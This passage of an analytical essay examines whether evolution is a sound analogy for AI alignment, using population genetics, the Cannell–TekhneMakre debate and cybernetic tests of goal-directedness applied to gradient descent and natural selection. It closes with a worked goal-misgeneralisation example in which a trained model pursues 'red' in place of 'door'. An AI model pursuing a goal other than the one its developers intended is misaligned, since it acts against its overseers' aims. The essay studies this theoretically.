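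Treating the animals as agents works much better. Once nearly everyone defects, an animal that cooperated would usually leave no offspring instead of 1. Each defector is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Every animal acts as if it were maximising its own fitness, yet average fitness is as low as it can be. This is a reason to prefer, as Okasha does, to treat organisms rather than selection as the agents.

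Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* describes other ways average fitness can fall. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness decreases even though the fitness of each combination of genes stays the same. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations, so a gene that helped a parent can harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes.

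### Fisher's theorem

Fisher, the geneticist behind the sex-ratio model, seemed to have proved in 1930 that selection could not lower average fitness. His fundamental theorem of natural selection says roughly that the rate at which fitness increases equals the genetic variance in fitness. For a population with separate generations, modern authors write it as:

change in average fitness due to changing gene frequencies = (additive genetic variance in fitness) / (average fitness)

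The variance measures how widely individuals differ, and its additive part is what we can predict by giving each gene a fixed effect and adding the effects. Fisher knew that average fitness can fall, and he published an example in 1941. But his theorem appears to rule out any such decline, because a variance cannot be negative, and he compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

In 1972 the theorist George Price worked out how both could be true. The theorem concerns only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each gene's effect stayed as it was in the first generation. The prisoner's dilemma example has just two inherited types, so all the variance is additive. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)² = 0.325, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2.89 gives 0.112. If cooperators had gone on leaving 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, the average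 would have risen by 0.112, to about 3.00, and eventually reached 4.6. But the spread of defectors lowered the success of both types, which reduced the average by 0.187, so the total change was −0.075.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that the part of the change in average fitness that Fisher singled out is exactly the part due to natural selection. Selection has no foresight, so Grafen thinks we should measure it by its effects under current conditions and count later changes in everyone's success separately. He also thinks the total change in average fitness is a poor guide to selection. One of his simulations concerns hawks, which fight over food, and doves, which do not. Hawks begin as 10% of the population and become more common each year, so selection is at work. But Grafen keeps the population the same size and measures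 each animal's fitness relative to the average, so average fitness is always 1. In the first year, selection adds about 0.0017 to average fitness, and the changing success of the two types removes the same amount.

Birch rejects this interpretation. Natural selection changed the mix of animals, and the new mix changed how well each type did, so selection caused both changes. Okasha had suggested reading the theorem as a claim about selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that when a gene's effect depends on how common other genes are, selection can never act in a constant environment, because it changes those frequencies whenever it acts. The claim is then only that average fitness rises when nothing interferes with its rise.

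Grafen and Birch agree about the arithmetic, and their disagreement over what to attribute to selection matters little for the evolution analogy. On Grafen's reading, natural selection resembles an agent that always shifts the population towards whatever is doing best now and never considers the consequences. That is accurate, but it means little more than that variants with more offspring become more common. The stronger claim that selection acts as if it wanted a fitter population does make predictions about the long run. It is accurate when a variant's effect on fitness does not depend on how common the variant is, inheritance does not break up good combinations of genes, and the environment stays much the same. The prisoner's dilemma violates only the first condition, but that is enough to make the population less fit instead of fitter.

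### Formal Darwinism and Birch's assessment

Grafen has also tried to justify treating organisms as agents, in a long-running project that he calls formal Darwinism. As Birch describes it, the project connects two kinds of mathematics. One is an equation of Price's for how selection changes the average of any inherited quantity. In its simplest form it is:

change in the average of p = (covariance of fitness with p) / (average fitness)

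Let p be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. In the first generation of the prisoner's dilemma example, the covariance between p and fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.7 − 4.6) = −0.171. Dividing by the mean fitness, 2.89, gives −0.059, which is the fall in the share of cooperators from 90% to 84%. The other kind of mathematics comes from economics and describes an agent who chooses the available option that scores highest on some measure. Here the options are an organism's possible traits and the measure is fitness.

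Grafen proved four connections between them, one of which follows from the rest. Their content is roughly as follows:

- All organisms have the best available trait if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available alternative would be favoured if it appeared.
- If all organisms fall short of the best trait by the same amount, selection has nothing to act on yet, but a better alternative would be favoured.
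- If organisms differ in how well they do, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness.

The proofs assume that mutation is absent, inheritance is fair, and all organisms face the same problems. The original version also excluded social interaction and frequency dependence, where fitness depends on how common a trait is. In 2006 Grafen extended the results to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness as the measure, but he still excluded frequency dependence.

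Birch then asks whether the connections show that natural selection maximises fitness, and he separates four things that this could mean.

| | Where a stable population ends up | Which way a changing population moves |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average | Average fitness is as high as it can be | Towards higher average fitness |
| Individual organisms | Every organism has the best trait available to it | Towards every organism having the best trait |

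Grafen's results concern individuals, so they have no bearing on the first row. Birch argues that they do not establish either claim in the second row. He imagines a gene with two versions, A and B, in which individuals with one of each have the best possible trait. If a population is entirely AB, a quarter of its offspring will be AA and another quarter BB, so half the next generation will lack the best trait. A population in which every individual has the best possible trait is therefore not always stable.

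A stable population can also contain imperfect organisms. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both the sickle-cell and ordinary versions in the population, so some children continue to inherit two sickle-cell copies. Populations can keep changing without their organisms coming closer to an ideal. Birch points to cycles that resemble rock, paper, scissors, like those of Sotala's toxin-producing bacteria, in which each new type beats the previous one.

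Grafen himself pointed out several of these problem cases, and his theorems remain true. They show what would have to hold if every organism were doing as well as it could, but not that populations usually reach that state or stay there.

A mutation may eventually remove an obstacle, for example by protecting its carriers against malaria without causing disease in anyone. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before a final stop where individuals do as well as they can against one another. Whether a population reaches that final stop depends on how often useful mutations occur and how long conditions stay the same. Birch therefore recommends identifying the circumstances in which selection leads to the best available trait, then checking whether those circumstances held. Okasha likewise concludes that theory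 alone gives no general reason to expect organisms to maximise fitness. Biologists can still treat an animal as a fitness-maximiser, but they need evidence about that animal and that trait.

### Do humans fail by the standard of maximal fitness?

Humans are also hard to judge against an as-if goal because several different ones fit human evolution. Proponents of the evolution analogy usually choose the most demanding one, maximal inclusive genetic fitness for each individual. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares tests this goal by imagining an offer to kill you and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness-maximiser would think this one of the best offers it could receive, but most people would be horrified. Soares also expects that parents would still love their children if the children moved from biological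 bodies into silicon and no longer had genomes.

These examples show that people do not value fitness above everything else, but no animal ever has. A commenter on the essay pointed out that evolutionary psychologists abandoned the idea that brains maximise fitness in the late 1980s, and that even before then few researchers had believed that animals' brains represented fitness. Moths do not value fitness above everything else, and neither did our ancestors, whose behaviour is supposed to illustrate the time before human desires and fitness diverged.

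In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023, the LessWrong user TekhneMakre uses a better test, which is whether a person who tried to have more children, with the opportunities they actually have, would succeed. Many people today obviously would. This test can distinguish modern people from their ancestors, because a forager who already devoted most of her effort to food, safety and her children might have gained little by trying harder. It is still hard to say how far people fall short, since that depends on which opportunities we count. A man who could donate sperm every week falls much further short if we count the children he could have that way than if we count only those he could bring up himself.

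### Cannell's population argument

Jacob Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He takes the as-if goal of human evolution to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and he judges success by species instead of by individual. He calculates that humans score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. For comparison, a population of eight billion is 40,000 times as large as one of 200,000. Cannell concludes that the growth of human intelligence, which Soares treats as a warning, was an enormous success by that measure.

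Cannell argues that human brains have spent thousands of years reshaping the world to suit human desires, not to maximise fitness. If those desires had been badly out of line with fitness, the reshaped world would contain few human genes. It contains a great many, so he concludes that the mismatch had only small effects. If intelligence had led other species to stop reproducing, he says, we might have found the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of elephant cities. He admits that we could not have observed such a failure in our own lineage, because we would not be here.

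In the dialogue, Cannell says that individual failures are irrelevant. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection depends on such differences. A population can also do well when most of its members do badly, because their departures from the goal partly cancel out. He accepts that this limits how far the argument applies to AI. If one system took over the world, there would be no population to average over. He compares this to a medieval person gaining powerful magic, and puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%.

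TekhneMakre's main objection is that Cannell has chosen the wrong as-if goal. Selection within a species favours a larger share of the next generation, whether or not the whole population grows. Suppose that animals with gene A reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but that each copy of A makes every animal in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene A is like defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Gene B has the opposite effects. A takes over and B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction. If selection favoured a larger total population, B would spread instead.

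Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, where a gene like A would put its carriers at a disadvantage. Another participant objected that, by TekhneMakre's measure, a gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. This sounds absurd only if we expect selection to avoid disasters. TekhneMakre accepted that species compete, but argued that nearly all the selection that built human brains took place among humans and their ancestors. Anyone who sees that a species became very numerous and concludes that evolution was aiming for numbers is choosing the goal after seeing the result.

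It is also hard to infer what people pursue from how many of them there are. One commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans. Cattle owe their numbers to farmers, so their high score isn't evidence of what cattle want. Humans owe theirs largely to technology, which people want for many reasons. A commenter on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* pointed out that surviving and spreading through the galaxy would help with almost any goal. A species that cared only about music would still want food, medicine and safety, and might become very numerous while pursuing them.

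Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about the future. TekhneMakre expects humans to score very badly on fitness once they have the power to do whatever they like, and mentions hoping for an end to the period in which copies of DNA increase. Cannell calls it circular to use such predictions as evidence of danger, and counts only what has already happened. But people's present wishes are part of what has already happened, and they are evidence about what people would do with more power. A commenter on *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* described two possibilities that fit the record so far. Human desires may robustly lead people to reproduce, or they may do so only while the world stays fairly similar to the ancestral one and human power stays limited. We cannot tell from today's large population which is true.

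The population argument works best as a reply to the claim that human intelligence has already been a disaster for human genes, but it is much weaker as evidence that humans pursue what selection favoured.

### Particular traits and people like ourselves

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala judges humans by the specific traits that selection favoured, and finds that people have mostly kept them. It is hard to choose those traits without being guided by how people turned out. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight treats fitness as evolution's only aim but suggests that we can still learn from lesser aims, such as keeping people away from rotting smells. If selection for fitness in general made people avoid rot, then selection aimed directly at avoiding rot should have done at least as well. We learn less when people lack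 a useful tendency, because it may have been hard to produce or may never have mattered much to reproduction.

The evidence from particular traits is therefore biased towards success, because an observer can explain away any missing tendency as one that selection never strongly favoured. We also cannot use Sotala's standard to grade humanity overall, because nobody has a complete list of traits or knows how much weight to give each.

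In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice proposes a standard closer to what people say they want. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behaviour, which peralice counts as wanting one's genes to continue, and the essay calls humans "(somewhat)" aligned. peralice adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have led to fewer people, because someone who cared only about having children might never have helped build the industrial civilisation that now feeds billions. A commenter doubted that anyone could define or measure this claim, and peralice agreed that it was the most speculative part of the essay.

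A more basic objection concerns the phrase "people who resemble them". Nearly all humans resemble one another in body and behaviour, so a childless person's wish for humanity to continue would come true if strangers had children. But selection favours variants that become more common than their rivals, and strangers' children may carry the rival variants. Few people want their own variants to replace everyone else's. TekhneMakre feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of one person, although that person's variants would then have the highest possible relative frequency. People may therefore want humanity to continue without wanting what selection favoured.

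The four standards also disagree about cases that have never arisen. A commenter on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* observed that many different reward functions would have produced the same evolutionary history so far. Some would give a high score to a future in which people had uploaded themselves into computer simulations, while others would give it zero. The table applies this point to the standards in the dispute over humans.

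| As-if goal | Humans today | Humans who live as simulations without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal inclusive genetic fitness for each individual | Far short of it | Complete failure |
| A large number of humans | Great success | Depends on whether simulated people count |
| The particular traits that selection favoured | Mostly kept | Depends on which traits the simulations preserve |
| A future full of people like ourselves | Partly shared | Possibly complete success |

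No discovery about the past would settle this disagreement. While all humans had bodies with DNA, spreading one's genes usually went together with passing on one's traits in other ways, so selection had no opportunity to favour one over the other.

### What an as-if goal can decide

A standard that is nobody's goal can still be useful, as TekhneMakre came to think during the dialogue with Cannell. TekhneMakre began by arguing that humans were misaligned with evolution, and ended by denying that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. The evolution analogy still worked, because it needed only a process that selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. TekhneMakre named this selection-misalignment. The term "values-misaligned" then applies only when one agent makes another whose goals trample on its own, so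 humans can be selection-misaligned with human evolution but not values-misaligned with it.

Cannell rejected the claim that evolution has no utility function. He argued that any process that pushes the world in a consistent direction is an optimiser, and that the direction is its utility function. TekhneMakre replied with the example of a program that searches for computer-chip layouts with short delays. The program clearly optimises, because the layouts it finds are much faster than random ones, but it has no preference about what happens to the chips afterwards or about anything else in the world. Cannell's use of the term is reasonable and would also cover the chip program, but it gives no way to rank futures that the process has never had to distinguish.

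An as-if goal can therefore name the criterion that decided which variants spread. The most accurate version of that criterion is relative reproductive success among human ancestors, and the analogy relies on it to claim that people want things other than what selection favoured. An as-if goal can also support local predictions. Under the assumptions of Fisher's sex-ratio model, a biologist who treats parents as trying to have as many grandchildren as possible will correctly expect them to produce more daughters when females are scarce. Such predictions hold where someone has checked the conditions, but they can fail badly elsewhere.

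Selection's as-if goal cannot settle how badly humans have departed from what selection favoured. A developer whose model does something unforeseen can say whether they wanted it, because their goal extends beyond the training examples. Natural selection has no such goal by which to judge sperm banks or simulated people. Soares grants in his essay that evolution is "not really the sort of entity that can want". Someone who says that humans are badly misaligned with evolution, or hardly misaligned, therefore has to choose a measure of distance and defend it. The possibility and mechanism versions of the analogy don't need such a measure, since any gap between the criterion and human desires is enough for them, but a prediction that AI systems will end up far from their training objective does.

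## Do natural selection and gradient descent pass the cybernetic tests?

Something has an as-if goal if attributing that goal to it helps an observer predict what it does. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) and related philosophy proposed tests for goals based on a system's organisation and behaviour instead. A mindless machine can pass these tests. If gradient descent passes one that natural selection fails, then AI training has a goal in a sense that evolution does not.

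### Control by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) built a classification of behaviour around this idea.

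They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock fails this loose test because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any particular end. A snake striking at a frog passes, but it fails a stricter test, which requires continuing negative feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. To pass the stricter test, an object's distance from its goal at each moment must control what it does next. A homing torpedo passes because signals from the target ship make it turn right if it veers to the left.

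Feedback can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but turns too far. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They compare the machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as it brings a glass of water closer to the mouth.

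### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel described two signs of a goal-directed system. Persistence means returning to a path towards an end state after a disturbance, and plasticity means reaching that end state from many starting points. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, contrast a thrown ball with a bacterium swimming towards food. If wind blows the ball off course, it does not return to its original path. The bacterium constantly strays but recovers, and it can start from anywhere in the region where the concentration of food rises.

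These signs concern only what a system does, not how, so they let in some odd cases. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and does so again if nudged. Nagel added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude the marble and other simple consequences of physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement somewhat obscure and thinks nobody has found a definition of this kind that excludes the marble without running into other problems. The marble is a problem here because textbooks often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill.

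### Gradient descent on one weight

Gradient descent moves a weight, w, against the slope of the loss. Take the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. Its slope is 2(w − 3), so with a step size of 0.1 the update rule is:

new w = w − 0.2(w − 3)

Starting from 0, the weight moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. If a fault in the computer pushes the weight to 10, the next step moves it to 8.6 and the following one to 7.48. A weight that starts at −5 moves to −3.4. The process therefore shows both persistence and plasticity.

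It also passes the strict test, because the size and direction of every correction depend on w − 3, the distance from the end state. Something similar happens when a language model learns from text. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. The correction at the model's output is then proportional to:

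(0, 1, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2)

This lowers the first and third scores and raises the second. The correction would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1.

Gradient descent can even overcorrect, the failure that Wiener's generation of engineers feared. With a step size of 1.1, a weight that starts at 0 jumps to 6.6, then to −1.32, then to about 8.18. Each jump leaves it 20% farther from 3 than before.

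Unlike the marble, the weight depends on a program that calculates the slope and uses it to move the weight back to 3. If developers switch that program off, a weight at 10 stays at 10. The feedback is part of the training process, so a finished model needs separate tests before anyone can say that it has a goal.

### No set point for the loss

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting. Gradient descent doesn't compare the loss with a desired loss. If we change the loss in the example to (w − 3)² + 100, the slope at each value of w stays the same, and so does every step. The weight still settles at 3, where the loss is now 100. A thermostat with a setting the room could never reach would leave the heating on for ever, but gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero.

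For the same reason, a weight can settle in a shallow valley of the loss while a deeper one lies elsewhere. Gradient descent then returns it to the same valley after a small disturbance, but a large one may move it to a different valley. Gradient descent is still persistent, but only within a limited range, as a homing torpedo is.

When training includes correct answers, the model's outputs have a set point, even though the loss has none. Reinforcement learning often lacks such a set point. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, samples several answers to a question and scores each one against the group's average. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) shows that GRPO's correction at the output contains the same difference between a token and the model's probabilities. But the model itself produced this token, and GRPO multiplies the difference by a factor that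 depends on the answer's score. If the model produced the second token in the example above and the factor is −1, the correction becomes (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), which makes that token less likely. The difference has the form of an error signal, but it measures the distance from a token the model happened to produce, and only the score connects it to what the developers want.

### Two learners that go in circles

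Some training does not lower any single number. In adversarial training, two networks learn against each other. One may learn to produce fake photographs while the other learns to tell them from real ones.

The simplest case has two weights, x and y, and the number xy. One learner adjusts x to lower this number, and the other adjusts y to raise it. With a step size of 0.1, the rules are:

new x = x − 0.1y

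new y = y + 0.1x

Neither learner can improve its position if both weights are 0, so that point would be a natural end state. But if the weights (x, y) start at (1, 0), they move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). After about 63 steps, they have circled (0, 0) once and are about 37% farther from it than at the start. Each learner follows its own slope correctly at every step, yet the pair fails the tests of persistence and plasticity.

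Practical adversarial training includes techniques to prevent this, and it sometimes settles down. The example shows only that gradient descent does not guarantee a stable end state. Similarly, the toxin-producing bacteria in Sotala's essay can replace one another in a cycle, even though each type spreads by leaving more descendants.

### Is the usual policy gradient a gradient?

Reinforcement learning raises a subtler difficulty. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and policy-gradient methods adjust it directly. Developers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

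The true slope of this discounted total also multiplies the correction for an action at step t by γ to the power t, so corrections for later actions count for less. Most implementations leave out this second factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight algorithms they examined in a popular software library omitted it. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms mentioned the omission.

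Nota and Thomas proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their proof uses a task with two choices. The agent first either continues, with probability p, or stops and gets no reward. If it continues, it has probability q of choosing an action that earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is pq.

They compare second derivatives, but two routes between the same points give the same result. If an update is the slope of a hill, then multiplying the slope by the distance travelled, all along a route, gives the height gained. That height cannot depend on the route. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The usual update gives:

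raising p first: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54

raising q first: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36

A function can't have two values at the same point, so no function has this update as its gradient. When γ is 1, both routes give 0.60, the actual increase in pq from 0.04 to 0.64.

An update can reach the maximum without following the steepest route. In this task, the usual update always raises both p and q, so the average reward rises towards its maximum of 1. But in another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single weight controls the agent's choice in every state, and the discount factor γ is 0. If p is now the probability of the better action, the first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative, so p keeps falling. The expected total reward is 198p − 99, so it falls from 0 at p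 = 1/2 towards −99. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 for simplicity, and say that longer tasks can produce similar failures when γ is 0.99 or higher.

Later work has narrowed the significance of this result. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the slope of the undiscounted total. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues proved that a version of the update without sampling noise reaches the best possible expected reward if every action in every state has its own adjustable number and training can start from any state. This guarantee does not cover the disastrous example, where one weight controls every state, or neural networks, which also share weights between states. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues showed that the error from omitting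 the factor shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

In October 2026, Nota and Thomas revised their paper to make its limits clearer. The update is a gradient when γ is 1 or when a task lasts only one step. Their theorem does not apply directly to complete algorithms such as PPO, a widely used method that works with batches of recorded experience and adds other changes.

The one-step exception covers much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason, because developers often treat a whole answer as a single action and mark it right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) showed that several popular methods of this kind perform gradient ascent on a definite objective. If P is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, the objective is P for the simplest form of REINFORCE. It is close to log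 P for rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, and close to the arcsine of the square root of P for GRPO.

These objectives give hard questions different amounts of weight. REINFORCE gives a small improvement the same weight whether the model gets the question right 1% of the time or half the time. In their idealised forms, GRPO gives an improvement on the harder question about five times as much weight as one on the easier question, and rejection sampling gives it 50 times as much. All three objectives are highest when the model always answers correctly, so this kind of training has a clear end state even though no one gives the model example answers to copy.

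### An allele with a 10% advantage

Natural selection also shows persistence and plasticity. Suppose that each animal has one parent and inherits its version of a gene, and that carriers of one version, allele A, leave 10% more offspring than the others. If A's share of the population is p, its share in the next generation is:

new p = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p)

A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.55 / 1.05, or about 0.524, and then to about 0.548. If a storm kills mostly carriers and the share falls to 0.2, it rises to about 0.216 in the next generation and passes 0.5 again after 15 generations. From any starting share above zero, A's share rises towards 1.

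However, once an allele's share reaches zero, the formula keeps it there. The allele returns only if a mutation recreates it or a carrier arrives from another population. Even useful alleles are easily lost when they are rare. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, as simple models assume, an allele that starts in a single carrier and gives a 10% advantage has only about an 18% chance of lasting.

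Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Davis and Recht point out that training on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce any. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in fewer than 1% of batches of eight attempts, and the other batches give training nothing to reinforce. Ordinary gradient descent on known answers can improve a model that has never produced the right output, because the slope gives the direction in which to change each weight.

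The strict test separates natural selection from gradient descent more clearly. Nothing in the population measures how far A is from taking over. A's share changes because carriers leave more offspring, owing to what A does for them. The pace of change also differs from that of a system corrected according to its distance from an end state. When A's share is 0.01, it has the farthest to go, but it gains only about 0.001 in a generation. It gains 0.024 at a share of 0.5, and about 0.001 again at 0.99. Pace alone would not settle the matter, since gradient descent can also be slow where the loss is nearly flat. But gradient descent on known answers calculates an error at every step, whereas selection calculates nothing.

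Sex ratios are the hardest case for this verdict. In Fisher's model, selection favours parents who produce more of the rarer sex, and this advantage shrinks as the numbers even out. If 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young, the average female has one more offspring than the average male. With 55 males and 45 females, the difference is about half an offspring, and with equal numbers it disappears. An engineer could reasonably call this negative feedback, because the distance from an even ratio controls the strength and direction of selection, even though nobody measures that distance.

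Selection corrects the sex ratio, but not reproductive success, which is the criterion the evolution analogy needs. It also has no general tendency to correct itself. When defectors replace cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, every animal's reproduction falls, and nothing in the process raises it again. Natural selection in general therefore fails the strict test, even though it sometimes produces a population that passes.

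### A new environment and a new training set

When the environment changes what natural selection favours, the process stays the same but heads for a new end state. Critics often say that natural selection cannot have a goal because such changes keep happening, but a change in the training data does much the same to gradient descent. If developers replace the loss (w − 3)² with (w + 2)², a weight that had settled at 3 moves to 2 and keeps going towards −2. Similarly, if a change in climate gives the 10% advantage to animals without allele A, A's share falls from 0.524 back to 0.5 and keeps falling.

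In cybernetics, a system can have a goal even if its target moves. Homing torpedoes are useful because ships move, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought continuous feedback was particularly effective when the goal moved.

The two processes do respond differently to very rapid changes. If the loss switches between the two versions at every step, the weight ends up moving back and forth between about 0.22 and 0.78, a compromise close to the midpoint between the two targets. Selection in this simple model doesn't reach a compromise. If allele A gains and loses its advantage in alternate generations, its share returns to its starting value every second generation. Neither process makes lasting progress towards either of the original end states.

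Sometimes the system changes its own conditions. As defectors spread, every animal meets more of them, and as a reinforcement learner's behavior changes, so do the situations it encounters. The worst of Nota and Thomas's examples goes wrong because the update ignores the learner's effect on those situations. The most basic kind of language-model training differs from natural selection here, because its fixed collection of text doesn't change in response to the model. But this difference doesn't hold for all AI training, because a reinforcement learner does affect its conditions.

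The cybernetic tests were meant to work without reference to anyone's mind. It therefore doesn't matter for these tests that developers change a training set for a reason while soot falls on trees for none, because that reason is in the developers' minds.

### Okasha and field theory

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether evolution could be goal-directed. Okasha writes that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that the evolutionary process is "in any sense goal-directed", but he adds that the products of evolution can be. A salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched is an example.

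Field theory, developed by the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, instead explains persistence and plasticity by a large external structure, or field, that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) gives the example of a dung beetle that rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle steers by the Milky Way, and when researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, they lost their way. The beetle's brain and muscles are necessary, but the guidance comes from outside the beetle.

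In field theory's account of evolution, a lineage corresponds to the beetle and its ecology to the Milky Way. Birds called white-throated rails flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and also became flightless. Field theory counts such selection-driven trends as goal-directed if the ecology stays stable for long enough, but it does not imply that any trend was inevitable. McShea and Babcock are more tentative in their 2024 paper, which lists evolutionary trends, with a question mark, among the areas where people explain things by purposes.

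Part of this dispute is about how much "goal-directed" should require. Neither side thinks evolution follows a plan. In field theory, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and even a ball in a bowl has a little. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that the theory may seem too broad, but reply that their idea of a field is no more permissive than the widely accepted idea of a mechanism. They would have trouble excluding gradient descent, since the stored data and the training program surround and guide the weights.

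Okasha doubts that looking for patterns in behaviour is the right approach. The same behaviour usually fits several goals, so it can't show which one a system has. A feedback test also has trouble with a salmon whose stream has dried up, because the fish is still trying to reach the stream even though no signals can come from it. He thinks the most promising alternative is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. Otherwise, he suggests, people may be projecting goals onto a mixed group of processes that remind them of deliberate action.

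The two processes also differ under his suggestion. A computer that trains a model on known answers stores those answers, compares the model's outputs with them and changes the weights accordingly, but a population doesn't store a representation of the traits it will evolve.

Field theory might support the evolution analogy less than its proponents hope. For the rails, it identifies the goal as flightlessness on a particular island, not inclusive genetic fitness. This is closer to Sotala's view that selection targets particular traits. And if a marble can be goal-directed, showing that evolution is also goal-directed does not show that it has a goal humans could betray.

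| Test | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback from a goal | Passes when training uses known answers; less clear in reinforcement learning | Fails in general; sex ratios come close |
| Persistence | Usually passes; adversarial training can fail | Passes while the favoured allele survives and conditions last |
| Plasticity | Usually passes; adversarial training can fail | Passes from any share above zero under steady selection |
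| Guidance by a field | Probably passes | Passes, according to field theory |
| Inner representation of the goal | Passes when training uses known answers | Fails |

Critics can therefore claim that gradient descent has a goal and natural selection has none if they choose a strict feedback test and the standard kind of training. The claim does not hold on every test, because both processes usually show persistence and plasticity.

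## What follows if gradient descent passes and natural selection fails?

Suppose critics choose the strict feedback test and training that uses known answers. Gradient descent then has a goal, low loss, and natural selection has none. Optimists and pessimists about AI can both try to use this difference, though it may change very little.

### Did humans have a target to miss?

An optimist might argue as follows.

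1. An agent can miss a target only if the process that produced it had one.
2. Natural selection had no target, so humans missed nothing.
3. Gradient descent does have a target, which is low loss.
4. So the human case is no evidence about whether AI systems will miss theirs.

This argument is a reconstruction. Michik comes close to it in contrasting untargeted evolution with AI, as does Sotala in pointing out that developers keep the criterion constant, but neither applies a cybernetic test.

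If gradient descent has a goal and natural selection doesn't, the analogy could still hold. Humans would not have missed a target in the way a homing torpedo can miss a ship. But a gap still opened between what people want and what selection favoured, and that gap may be evidence about AI even if it isn't a miss in that sense. The lack of a goal would weaken the analogy only if it helped cause the gap.

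The optimist therefore needs the causal claim that a process with a goal tends to pass that goal on to whatever it produces.

### What feedback corrects

A factory might test each thermostat against an accurate thermometer and adjust it until the two agree. The factory passes the strict test, because the remaining disagreement controls each adjustment. The finished thermostat passes too, but its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, not to agree with the factory's thermometer.

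Two weights are enough to show how this happens in training. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, every door in training is red. Suppose a model gives each object a score and walks to the object with the highest one:

score = u × (1 for a door, 0 otherwise) + v × (1 for something red, 0 otherwise)

The training data contain only red doors, and the correct score for each is 1. The loss is (u + v − 1)². Its slope with respect to each weight is 2(u + v − 1), so every update changes u and v by the same amount. If u starts at 0 and v at 0.6, a step size of 0.1 moves them to 0.08 and 0.68, then to about 0.13 and 0.73. They settle at 0.2 and 0.8, where the loss is zero. In a new maze, this model scores a blue door 0.2 and a red wall 0.8, so it walks to the wall.

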